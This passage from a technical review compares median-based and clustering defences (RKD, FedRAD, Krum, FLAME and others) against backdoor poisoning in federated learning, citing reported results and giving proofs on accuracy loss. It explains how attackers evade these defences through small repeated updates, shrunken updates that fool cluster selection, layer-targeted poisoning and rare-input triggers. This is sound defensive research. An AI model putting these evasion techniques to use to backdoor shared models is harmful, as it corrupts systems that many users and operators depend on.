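| Adaptive trigger (A3FL) | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 |
| Parameter flipping (F3BA) | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |
| Anti-distillation (ADBA) | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 |
| Scaling (TSBA) | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |
| Distributed trigger (DBA) | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.9 |

Across these tests, Alharbi and colleagues report main task accuracy above 80% and attack success below 17%. Because α changes with the attack, the tests cannot show which attack is hardest to stop. For example, they tested the distributed trigger only when clients' data was fairly even. RKD also did better than the other methods in separate experiments on evenly distributed data, although the others had some resistance there when fewer clients were malicious.

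The 80% and 17% figures are hard to check because both the paper and the thesis present the results as curves over training rounds, without a table of final values. The thesis also gives inconsistent limits for the defence. Its comparison of methods describes RKD as stable with up to 50% of clients malicious, while its conclusion claims high accuracy and low attack success with up to 60%.

The 2026 follow-up, *SD-CSFL*, gives another reason for caution. It reports results for the same adaptive-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, again with 30 clients but with milder heterogeneity (α = 0.5). Attack success against its defence stayed below 20% with 20% of clients malicious, but reached about 40% with 40% malicious and about 60% with 60% malicious. The network was smaller than RKD's ResNet-18, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, *SD-CSFL* presents its method as stronger than RKD, which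 it calls "limited against adaptive and diverse attack scenarios". That is hard to reconcile with RKD keeping attack success below 17% on more uneven data.

### The missing comparison with simpler rules

Alharbi and colleagues compared RKD with seven methods, but not with the coordinate-wise median or Krum. Four of the seven are defences: FedRAD, FLAME (which clusters clients and adds noise), RLR (which adjusts learning rates according to how well updates agree) and FoolsGold (which gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar). The other three, FedAvg, FedDF and FedBE, are not defences, though FedDF and FedBE use distillation to cope with heterogeneous data.

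The experiments therefore cannot show how much RKD improves on using the median as the new model. The thesis and *SD-CSFL* later plotted RKD alongside the coordinate-wise median and Multi-Krum, but again gave no tables of final accuracy or attack success.

RKD took 42 seconds to run, compared with 37 for FLAME, 142 for FedDF, 199 for FedBE and 0.02 for RLR. Alharbi and colleagues attribute RKD's speed to clustering single scores instead of whole models. That cannot explain why RKD is faster than FedDF, which does not cluster clients. RKD may save time by distilling from fewer models.

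### Why a collapsed model has low attack success

In a separate Fashion-MNIST experiment, Alharbi and colleagues varied heterogeneity (α = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1) while 60% of clients ran the parameter-flipping attack. At α = 0.3, many of the other methods kept high accuracy but let the backdoor through. At α = 0.1, some of them had low attack success, but Alharbi and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had collapsed.

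A collapsed model has failed to learn the main task. If it predicts the same class for every image, its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. Its attack success rate is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. A model that guesses at random has an attack success rate of about 10%. None of these numbers reflects how well the server excluded malicious clients.

Attack success is therefore meaningful only alongside main task accuracy, especially for defences that discard many clients, since these are more likely to stop a model from learning when each client holds only a few classes. Alharbi and colleagues report that models trained with RKD still learned at α = 0.1, but were less accurate than on more even data. More extreme skew could lower accuracy further or make the clustering reject more honest clients, according to the thesis.

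### Removing one part at a time

Alharbi and colleagues tested three reduced versions of RKD against the distributed-trigger attack with 20% and 40% of clients malicious, and against parameter flipping with 60% malicious.

- Without median selection, RKD still held at 20%. It was noticeably weaker at 40%. At 60%, attack success rose and accuracy fell compared with the full method, and attack success became unstable from round to round.
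- Without clustering or median selection, leaving only distillation, the defence was reasonable at 20% and dropped sharply at 40%. At 60% the model performed very badly, and its mistakes matched the attackers' target.
- Without distillation, attack success stayed low, but accuracy was about 20% lower than with the full method.

These results are the most direct evidence that median selection can help against backdoors. Some malicious models evidently get through the clustering, and selecting models near the median reduces the damage they do. The results also suggest that distillation mainly restores accuracy. Alharbi and colleagues intended it to deal with subtle backdoors, but attack success was low without it, and distillation alone failed once 40% of clients were malicious.

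Distillation restores a substantial amount of accuracy, which shows how much the filtering removes. Clustering and median selection alone would give the server a safer model that performs much worse on its main task.

The ablation did not test median selection and distillation without clustering, so the effect of the median on an unfiltered set of clients remains unknown. The attack also changed between 40% and 60% attackers, so the further decline at 60% could come from the different attack as well as the larger number of attackers.

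### How RKD can work with a dishonest majority

When 18 of 30 clients are malicious, a median of all the models offers no protection, so the clustering must remove enough attackers for the median to work. If it keeps all 12 honest clients, it must reject at least seven of the 18 malicious ones to leave an honest majority. If it keeps only six honest clients, it must reject at least 13.

The cut-off can impose an even stricter requirement. As shown earlier, fewer than a fifth of the distances can exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. With $k=2$ and all 12 honest clients in the cluster, median selection can remove every malicious model only if the cluster contains at most two. The clustering must therefore have already rejected at least 16 of the 18 malicious models to keep the average free of poisoned models.

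Clustering alone does not show which cluster is honest. Like RKD, FLAME uses HDBSCAN, but it keeps the largest cluster. Gai, Wang and colleagues point out in *FedAMM* that this only works when malicious clients are in the minority. RKD keeps the cluster most similar to the global model, whatever its size. In principle, it can therefore withstand a dishonest majority, but only if attackers' models move further from the global model than honest clients' models do.

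Suppose the global model has length 100, 12 honest clients send updates with lengths between 4 and 6, and 18 attackers shrink theirs to 2. If all the updates are at right angles to the global model, the honest scores lie between 0.9982 and 0.9992, and the attackers all score 0.9998. The server would keep the attackers and reject every honest client. Median selection could not correct this, because the cluster would contain only poisoned models.

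The scaling attack in the tests does shrink updates, and Alharbi and colleagues report that RKD withstood it. But that attack shrinks them only enough to look normal in size, whereas an attacker who knew RKD's rule would make them smaller than normal. Smaller updates also plant the backdoor more slowly, although with the honest clients excluded, nothing would dilute it.

Gai and colleagues choose the honest cluster differently, by comparing which parameters matter most and least to each model. They cite earlier research in which honest models had these parameters in common and malicious models did not. When more than half the clients were malicious, however, they found that malicious models resembled one another more closely than honest ones did. With 80% of clients malicious, they report attack success of 1.14% on MNIST, 0.28% on Fashion-MNIST and 5.53% on CIFAR-10. So a server can withstand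 a dishonest majority, but it must assume something about how malicious models differ from honest ones, and the reversal shows that this assumption may depend on how many attackers there are.

### FedRAD and the median of predictions

FedRAD, by Sturluson and colleagues, applies the median to the models' predictions instead of their parameters. The server runs every client model on a set of unlabelled images. For each image and each class, it finds the median logit and gives one point to the client whose model produced it. With 10,000 images and ten classes, the server gives out 100,000 points, or about 3,333 per client if 30 clients receive equal shares.

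The server weights each client's model by the client's points multiplied by the size of its dataset, and averages the models. It then distils the averaged model as RKD does, except that the targets come from the median logits instead of the mean. The server doesn't have to keep or discard any client outright, although a client that never gives the median gets a weight of zero.

Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST with 30 clients for 30 rounds. In one test, ten clients labelled every digit as 0. The table gives the share of test images that the global model misclassified. In this study, α sets how unevenly each digit's images are divided among the clients.

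| Method | Even data | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 17.3% | 74.9% | 38.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25.1% | 48.5% | 90.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 31.2% | 10.8% | 60.8% |
| Distillation from median logits | 8.3% | 9.2% | 16.7% |
| FedRAD | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13.1% |

Several of the higher figures varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between runs, so the ranking of the first three methods is unreliable. The coordinate-wise median also had 81% error at α = 0.1 without any attack. FedRAD's advantage is much clearer, and most of it comes from using median logits as targets.

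The weights matter more when clients send noise. When ten clients added large random values to their parameters and data was evenly distributed, distillation from median logits alone had an error of 81.0%, because the student started from a plain average that included the noisy models. FedRAD's error was 5.4%. FedRAD performed poorly when ten clients sent noise and another ten sent models trained on mislabelled data, leaving only ten honest clients. Its error was then 60% on evenly distributed data, although no other method learned anything.

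None of these experiments tested a backdoor. A backdoored model is meant to behave like an honest one on clean images, so it should produce the median logit about as often and keep a similar weight. Alharbi and colleagues make the related criticism that FedRAD transfers backdoors because it does not exclude outlying models. RKD compares parameters, so it can reject a model that behaves normally on clean images. It then averages the remaining teachers' logits, but it could take their median instead, as FedRAD does.

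### The unlabelled images

Both methods need images on the server that resemble the clients' data. RKD's set is 16% of the training data and is separate from the clients' data. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that is 8,000 images for the server and an average of 1,400 for each of the 30 clients. Giving the server nearly six times as many images as a typical client is a generous assumption for a method meant to learn from data that the server cannot collect. Alharbi acknowledges in the thesis that assembling such a set may be impractical.

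Sturluson and colleagues tested whether the content of the images matters by replacing them with random noise. With even data and no attack, FedRAD's error barely changed, from 5.29% to 5.32%. It was also 5.29% when ten clients sent noisy models. But when ten clients labelled every digit as 0, the error rose from 5.89% to 90.20%, the same as for a model that answers 0 for every MNIST image. Noise images were therefore enough to detect noisy models, but not models that had learned the wrong labels.

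Synthetic images are a possible compromise. *SD-CSFL* scores client models on generated images, without distillation, although held-out real images gave slightly higher accuracy. It does not show whether synthetic images would also restore the accuracy that RKD loses through filtering, because distillation would have to use them to teach the student the main task.

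## How far the median lowers attack success, and which backdoors survive it

In some independent tests, a median cuts the attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors from nearly 90% to under 1%, but in others it does not lower ASR at all. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacks tested. A median usually limits the effect of a few greatly enlarged updates, but it often fails when attackers send updates of ordinary size for hundreds of rounds.

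Most of these tests use the median as the new global model. None selects client models by their distance from a median model, so the closest evidence on selection comes from Krum, Multi-Krum and a few related rules.

### Enlarged updates

Dao and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on two image datasets, with a tenth of the clients malicious. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.5, and the server picked ten per round. FEMNIST, a version of EMNIST in which each client holds one person's handwriting, has 3,550 clients, and the server picked 30 per round. The attacks began only after the global model had converged and trained for a while under the defence.

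Under plain averaging, a single round of enlarged updates gave an ASR of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwriting. On handwriting, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all lowered the ASR below 1%. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median lowered it to 23.3%, the coordinate-wise median to 49.8% and Krum only to 75.8%. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to the enlarged updates being close to one another, which gives them good scores.

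The coordinate-wise median's result on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because attack success was only 0.8% with the trimmed mean, a closely related rule. The figures don't show how much results varied between runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

### Repeated updates of ordinary size

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues had already reported in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) that targeted poisoning could succeed against both Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Dao and colleagues' main experiment confirms this for several kinds of trigger. The table gives average ASR over the last 30 rounds of their 300-round attack with updates of ordinary size.

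| Attack | Averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 59.5% | 81.0% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, distributed trigger | 37.8% | 16.2% | 61.6% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, edge cases | 46.6% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, generated trigger (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
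| FEMNIST, fixed trigger | 65.2% | 26.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, edge cases | 91.6% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| FEMNIST, adaptive trigger (A3FL) | 60.1% | 53.7% | 98.6% | 3.4% |
| FEMNIST, generated trigger (IBA) | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

Edge-case attacks use unusual inputs instead of an added pattern, and IBA trains a second neural network to generate the trigger. The table omits the distributed trigger on FEMNIST, which failed even against averaging.

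The coordinate-wise median clearly helped in only two of the nine rows, and the geometric median in none. Malicious majorities are too rare to explain this. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten clients at random each round, attackers make up at least half of those drawn about once in 1,500 rounds.

Step size may explain part of the geometric median's poor results. Under averaging, the fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 peaked at 70.5% success and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack. It peaked at 90.9% under the coordinate-wise median but stayed above 50% for only six rounds, and it peaked at 95.9% under the geometric median and stayed above 50% for 70 rounds. When Dao and colleagues raised the server learning rate under plain averaging, attacks were also stronger and were forgotten faster. They set that rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. If the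 median rules moved the global model further per round than averaging did, the comparison understates how well they defend against the backdoor.

These results cover only images. Dao and colleagues also attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments and a tweet sentiment classifier, and the attack success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. They did not test a median or any other defence on the text models.

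Zhang and colleagues compared many more combinations in FLPoison, the benchmark from their 2025 *SoK*. All clients take part in every round, and the uneven data again has α = 0.5. The table gives ASR averaged over seven targeted attacks, for clients that make several passes over their data before sending an update. One of the seven only changes labels and plants no backdoor, and it rarely succeeds, which lowers the averages.

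| Data | Averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 90.9% | 59.4% | 85.6% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| MNIST, uneven | 75.7% | 49.7% | 64.5% | 45.8% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, even | 41.6% | 51.6% | 53.4% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 55.8% | 59.2% | 57.6% | 10.5% | 8.2% |

On CIFAR-10, neither median did better than averaging. On MNIST, the coordinate-wise median lowered ASR by 26 to 32 percentage points but still left about half the attacks working. It did better when clients sent an update after a single training step, lowering ASR from 77.7% to 21.1% on evenly divided MNIST and from 72.2% to 53.2% on evenly divided CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several local passes let an attacker add the backdoor gradually without much reducing main task accuracy.

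Krum and Multi-Krum did far better on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues do not mention excluding images that already belong to the target class when they define ASR, so scores of 8% to 10% may mean that the backdoors almost never worked.

Two other rules in the benchmark combine selection with a median. Bulyan had an average ASR of 27.8% on MNIST and 11.3% on CIFAR-10 across all settings. SignGuard rejects updates whose length is too far above or below the median length, then clusters the rest by the signs of their entries. Its averages were 33.6% and 37.3%, compared with 42.4% and 54.5% for the coordinate-wise median.

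### A small federation of aircraft operators

Many organisations that might use federated learning, such as airlines or hospitals, would do so in small groups. Mitra and colleagues tested a group of four clients using NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines run until failure. Each client held data on 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one kind of fault, and the other two had engines with two kinds. A small network of 30,018 parameters predicted how many operating cycles each engine had left and whether it would fail within 30.

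One malicious client used an unusual reading from one temperature sensor as a trigger to make the model classify a failing engine as healthy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases close to failure that the model classifies as healthy when the trigger is present. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Setting | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
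|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9 ± 7.9% | 49.8 ± 22.1% | 49.8 ± 22.1% | 6.4 ± 10.0% |
| Six clients | 45.8 ± 25.6% | 18.2 ± 6.9% | 11.6 ± 3.4% | 3.4 ± 2.1% |
| Four clients, harder data | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 92.6 ± 7.1% | 92.6 ± 7.1% | 16.1 ± 12.5% |

Under averaging with four clients, the attacked model's estimates of remaining life were off by 16.9 cycles on clean data, compared with 16.6 without an attack. The median roughly halved the attack success rate, to about 50%.

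The median offers little protection with four clients. If the attacker's values look like honest ones, the attacker supplies one of the two middle values for about half the parameters, and that value makes up half the result. The attacker's average influence is then a quarter, the same as under averaging.

With six clients and still one attacker, ASR under the median was only 11.6%. Part of that improvement comes from dilution, since the attacker's share of clients fell from 25% to 17% and ASR fell by half even under plain averaging. But the median cut the remaining ASR by three quarters, so it helped more than it did with four clients.

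On the harder data, from engines that operate under six flight conditions instead of one, the median barely lowered the attack success rate. Even with Krum, the rate was still 16.1%.

With four clients and one assumed attacker, Krum returns one of the two most similar updates. That choice kept ASR at zero in two of the five runs. Krum also discards the other three clients' training in every round, and its error on remaining life rose to 19.6 cycles under attack, compared with 17.4 for the median.

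Mitra and colleagues also tested two malicious clients at once, in an attack designed to ruin accuracy. Each attacker reversed its update and enlarged it tenfold. With four clients, two attackers are half the total, which is the median's breakdown point. The median's error rose to 84 cycles, the same as with no defence, while Krum's averaged 24. With six clients, two attackers are a third of the total, and the median's error was 37 cycles. The trimmed mean still failed completely because it dropped only one value at each end. The runs did not test how well two colluding clients could plant a backdoor.

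The measured ASR also depends on the training round at which Mitra and colleagues report it. For each run, they use the round with the best score on clean test data. In a related experiment with personalised models, one run reached its best score at round 11, with an ASR of 14%, while another reached it at round 45, with an ASR of 100%. If the best round comes early, a defence can look effective only because the backdoor has not yet built up. This may partly explain the wide spread between runs.

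### Prompt learning and harder tasks

In federated prompt learning, the attacker can manipulate far fewer parameters. Clients share a large, fixed pre-trained model and train only a prompt, which is a short set of vectors that the model receives along with its normal input. In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) attacked such a system built on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and each learned its own faint noise pattern as a trigger.

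The table shows attack success on five datasets. SABRE-FL is Khan and colleagues' own defence, and FLAME is the clustering defence included in RKD's tests.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy under averaging | Averaging | Coordinate-wise median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 94.2% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Food | 90.0% | 20.6% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Flowers | 77.9% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
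| Textures | 65.6% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft models | 32.8% | 93.9% | 79.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |

The median changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. It cut attack success by two thirds to three quarters on the three easier datasets, but by less than a fifth on the two harder ones.

The turbofan results follow the same pattern, with the median nearly useless on the harder data. A plausible reason is that honest clients' updates vary more when the clients have not learned the task well, so a poisoned update can more easily fall within the honest range. Neither study measured this variation, so the explanation is a guess. The datasets also differ in other ways, including how strong the attack was to begin with.

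### How a poisoned update passes for an honest one

The median has no advantage over the mean against a poisoned update that differs only slightly from an honest one. Suppose the values that $K$ clients send for one parameter all come from the same distribution, and one client then adds a small amount $s$ to its value. The mean moves by $s/K$. For the median, consider first what happens if every client adds $s$. The median then moves by exactly $s$. Since the clients are interchangeable, each accounts for an equal part of that movement on average, so for small $s$

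$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shift of median}] \approx \frac{s}{K}$$

The mean and the median differ only when $s$ is large. As $s$ grows, the mean keeps shifting, while the median stops at the limit calculated earlier, about 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of clients are dishonest. An attacker who stays inside the honest spread never reaches that limit. Dao and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the median's failure against repeated attacks. Their malicious clients poisoned less than a third of each training batch, so the resulting updates differed only subtly from honest ones.

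A poisoned update can stand out as a whole even when no single parameter looks unusual. Suppose that the parameters of honest updates differ from the median by independent, normally distributed amounts, and that a poisoned update's differences have a 10% larger standard deviation. This is too small to notice in any one parameter, but over a million parameters it raises the squared distance from the median by about 150 times the standard deviation of that squared distance among honest updates. Krum and median-based selection can use this information, but the coordinate-wise median can't because it treats each parameter separately.

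This probably explains why Krum did so much better than the medians against the fixed trigger. Dao and colleagues also ran Multi-Krum as a detector and gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. On CIFAR-10, it detected 83% of the poisoned updates for the fixed trigger, and ASR fell to 12.2%.

On FEMNIST, the same detector found only 26% of the poisoned updates. Honest updates differ more there because people's handwriting differs, so distance is a weaker clue. The detector found 2.1% for the edge-case attack and 0.2% for IBA, while random picks would have found more than 10%. The poisoned updates in these two attacks were closer to the rest than the honest updates were. Any rule that selects typical models would then favour the attacker, which fits with Krum's ASR of 96.5% and 100%.

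### Small shifts, few parameters and rare inputs

Small shifts become effective when an attacker repeats them. Suppose one attacker among ten pushes a parameter in the same direction every round, as far as the median allows, which is 0.14 standard deviations. The median's own random error is about 0.4 standard deviations per round, but its direction varies, so the errors partly cancel. After nine rounds, the attacker's total push exceeds the typical accumulated error. After 300 rounds, the push totals 42 standard deviations and the accumulated error is typically 7.

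Honest training counteracts some of this. When the server used the coordinate-wise median, the fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 faded within six rounds after the attackers left. But while attackers keep returning, they can renew the backdoor faster than honest clients erase it. A median computed afresh in each round does not account for earlier pushes, whereas Alistarh and colleagues' method tracks each machine's running total.

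Some backdoors need changes to only a small part of the network. As calculated earlier, such changes barely affect the distance between whole models. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Foroughi and colleagues in which attackers poisoned only a few important layers. The attack got past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME, with an ASR of up to 97%. Mitra and colleagues expect that such an attack would also defeat their own Krum defence.

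The coordinate-wise median should resist this kind of backdoor when honest clients hardly change the affected parameters, because their values then lie close together and the median stays within their range whatever a minority of clients sends. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses parameters on which honest clients disagree. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, and it failed in Foroughi and colleagues' study, which suggests that honest clients may disagree on the important layers.

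Rare inputs cause a different problem. In an edge-case attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker mislabels handwritten digits from old Swedish documents. Few honest clients hold such images, so few honest updates push the model towards the right answer, and the median cannot make up for the missing updates.

Semantic backdoors exploit the same weakness. Their trigger is a natural feature of the scene, so the attacker does not have to alter the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, taught a model to classify green cars as birds. If almost no honest client has photographs of green cars, the attacker's updates may be the only ones that have much effect on how the model classifies them.

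Dao and colleagues' results fit this account. Edge-case ASR on FEMNIST was 88.5% under the coordinate-wise median, barely below the 91.6% under averaging. It remained above 50% for 50 rounds after the attack. The fixed trigger's ASR on the same data was only 26.4% under the median. Dao and colleagues suggest that a model has to memorise a fixed pattern, which ordinary training soon disrupts, whereas features learned from unusual images last longer.

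As noted earlier, adaptive and generated triggers can fool even an unpoisoned model, so they survive partly for a reason unrelated to aggregation.

### The objection that general statistics miss backdoors

*MARS* (2025) argues more broadly that existing defences fail because they rely on general statistics that are only loosely tied to backdoors. A distance or a median shows whether an update is unusual, but not what the resulting model does when a trigger appears. MARS instead rates how strongly each neuron appears to contribute to a backdoor.

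The detection rates on FEMNIST are strong evidence for this objection, since distance pointed to the wrong clients in two attacks. FLAME's results also support it, because the statistics FLAME relies on, the lengths of updates and the angles between them, worked well in one setting and failed in another. In Khan and colleagues' test on aircraft models, FLAME lowered ASR from 93.9% to 16.4%. In Dao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it found only 11.5% of the malicious updates for the fixed trigger, and ASR was 84.2%, higher than under plain averaging.

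In SABRE-FL, clients send the server CLIP's numerical representations of their images, and a detector checks these for signs of a trigger. This method had the lowest ASR on all five datasets, but clients must reveal more about their data, and the server needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. Khan and colleagues trained the detector on images poisoned by the same method as the attack, so their results do not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

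A median requires no clean data, no examples of triggers and no guess about what the attacker wants. It is also fast. In Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST runs, combining the updates took 0.33 seconds with the coordinate-wise median and 0.35 seconds with averaging. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST runs, the median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as the mean, but DeepSight, which inspects each model's structure and predictions, took 1.7 million times as long.

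The median also reduces the damage from attacks that a backdoor detector might miss. Across eight attacks meant to ruin accuracy on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 72.5% with the coordinate-wise median and 62.4% with averaging. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 68.8% and 57.2%. By limiting the effect of enlarged updates, the median makes it harder to plant a backdoor in a single round. The attacker has to keep malicious clients in the training for longer, which gives a backdoor detector more chances to find them.

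## The accuracy cost when clients hold different data

The median protects a model by giving little influence to values far from the middle. Honest clients with unusual data also send such values, so the median can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking. The loss is usually small when clients hold similar data, but if their data differs greatly, the model may fail to learn most of the classes.

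### An unusual client and an attacker can send the same update

Suppose nine of ten clients send 0 for some parameter and the tenth sends 10. The correct result is the mean of the honest clients' values, which is 1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the tenth is an attacker. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The median returns 0, which is correct if the tenth client is an attacker but discards everything that client learned if it is honest.

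Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for every method, the squared length of the gradient at the final model is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$ in the worst case, however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the share of dishonest clients, and $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the mean honest gradient.

The ten-client example gives the same formula. If a share $\delta$ of clients lies at distance $D$ from the rest and all of them are honest, then $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. The two possible right answers are $\delta D$ apart, so the squared error in at least one case is no smaller than

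$$\left(\frac{\delta D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $D = 10$, this is 0.25, or 0.5 squared.

If a server knew all its clients were honest, it could take the mean and avoid this error. The median protects against an attack, but it introduces some error whether or not an attack occurs.

### Two examples of the gap between the median and the mean

In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, each client holds either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. With 21 clients, 11 might hold −1 and ten +1. The mean is −0.05, but the median is −1. The geometric median is also −1, because in one dimension it equals the ordinary median, and Krum returns −1 too. If one client switches from −1 to +1, the mean moves by only 0.10, while the median jumps from −1 to +1. The median fails here, even though no client is an outlier, because no client holds a value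 near the middle.

The second example comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*. Three clients train a model with a single parameter $x$, and their losses are

$$f_i(x) = \frac{(x-a_i)^2}{2}, \qquad a_1 = 1,\quad a_2 = 2,\quad a_3 = 10$$

Each client's gradient is $x - a_i$. The median of the three gradients is always $x - 2$, so training with the median stops at $x = 2$. The gradients there are 1, 0 and −8, with a mean of −2.33, so a larger $x$ would still reduce the average loss. The mean gradient is $x - 4.33$, so training with the mean stops at $x = 4.33$, where the average loss is lowest.

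A server that uses the median only to select clients does even worse here. The third client's gradient is 8 away from the median, and the other two are 1 and 0 away. The cut-off of three scaled median absolute deviations is 5.4, so the server drops the third client in every round, averages the other two and stops at $x=1.5$.

| Rule | Final $x$ | Loss of client 1 | Loss of client 2 | Loss of client 3 | Average loss |
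|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4.33 | 5.56 | 2.72 | 16.06 | 8.11 |
| Median of the gradients | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 32.00 | 10.83 |
| Selection around the median, then averaging | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 36.13 | 12.13 |

Under both median rules, the first two clients are better off than under averaging, and only the third is worse off. This would be the right outcome if the third client were an attacker. Raising $a_3$ from 10 to 1,000 would move the average to 334 and leave the median at 2.

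### A limit on how far median training can improve

Chen and colleagues proved a general result about this gap. Let $\nabla f(\theta^t)$ be the gradient of the average loss, $\bar m^t$ the expected coordinate-wise median of the clients' gradients, and $G_t = \lVert \nabla f(\theta^t) - \bar m^t\rVert$ the distance between them. After $T$ steps of training with the median,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\theta^t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{A}{\sqrt T} \;+\; \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[G_t^2 + \lVert \bar m^t\rVert\, G_t\Bigr]$$

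The constant $A$ depends on the starting loss, the smoothness of the loss, the number of parameters, the noise in the median and the largest possible gap, but not on $T$. The first term therefore shrinks as training continues, but the second shrinks only if the gap between median and mean does. Median training is thus guaranteed only to reach a point where the true gradient is about as large as that gap.

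The theorem assumes that each client's gradient is correct on average, that the loss is smooth, and that the gap and the median's variance are bounded. It does not require clients to have similar data, and it covers the non-convex losses of neural networks.

The formula is an upper limit, so training might do better in practice. Chen and colleagues therefore also constructed a problem where the final gradient is at least as large as the gap. The same happens in their three-client example, where the gap is 2.33 for every $x$ and the true gradient has length 2.33 when training stops.

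The mean and median of a list never differ by more than its standard deviation. Applying this to every parameter limits the gap to $G_t \le \zeta$ when clients send exact gradients. Different data doesn't always produce a large gap. For example, clients with $a$ = 1, 2 and 3 have a mean and median of 2. The gap can be large only when the values are lopsided, as in 1, 2 and 10, or when none are near the middle, as with +1 and −1.

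Unlike the skewness error in Yin and colleagues' analysis, this gap can persist however much data each client collects.

A large network can sometimes close the gap during training. Chen and colleagues note that when a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, all the clients' gradients are small, so their median and mean are both near zero. Training has to reach that accuracy first, however. Karimireddy and colleagues measured a related effect on MNIST, where widening the network reduced the disagreement between clients relative to the overall gradient.

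Chen and colleagues tested signSGD rather than the median itself. SignSGD moves every parameter by a fixed amount in the direction indicated by most clients' gradients, and they proved that it follows the sign of the coordinate-wise median. They gave each machine only one or two of the ten MNIST digits. On a small subset of the images, training got stuck while the true gradient was still large. On the full dataset with ten machines, both training and test accuracy were very poor.

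The same leftover error can make averaging the better choice under a weak attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) compares averaging with robust rules when attackers change only the labels of their training data. The leftover error is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule and $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean. Here $\xi$ measures how much the clients' data differs, $\rho$ depends on the rule, $\delta$ is the poisoned share and $A$ now measures how much the false labels disturb the gradients. The mean has the smaller error if the clients' data differs greatly and the false labels disturb the gradients only moderately. The comparison concerns how well the model learns its main task, not whether it contains a backdoor.

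### How rare classes disappear

Karimireddy and colleagues showed in 2020 how large the accuracy loss can be without an attacker. They removed images from MNIST until each digit was about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal slice. The number of clients is 20 in the main text but 24 in the appendix.

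The table gives test accuracy in this experiment and in a second one, described below, where a fifth of the clients copied an honest client. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Copying, similar data | Copying, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
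| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |

Without an attack, differences between clients' data barely lowered accuracy under averaging but lowered it by 17 percentage points under the coordinate-wise median. Larger training batches would not have fixed this, because they reduce the random noise in each client's gradient but not the differences between clients.

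The way the images were divided explains the result. With 20 clients, about ten held only the most common digit and five held only the second most common. The seven rarest digits together made up an eighth of the data, so only two or three clients held any of them, and updates that taught the model these digits were always a small minority.

The effect is easiest to see in a single parameter, the bias that raises or lowers the model's score for one rare digit. For an image of another digit, the gradient for this parameter equals $p$, the probability that the model gives to the rare digit. For an image of the rare digit, it equals $p-1$. Suppose that one client in 20 holds only the rare digit, the others hold none of it, and $p$ is about the same for all of them. Then

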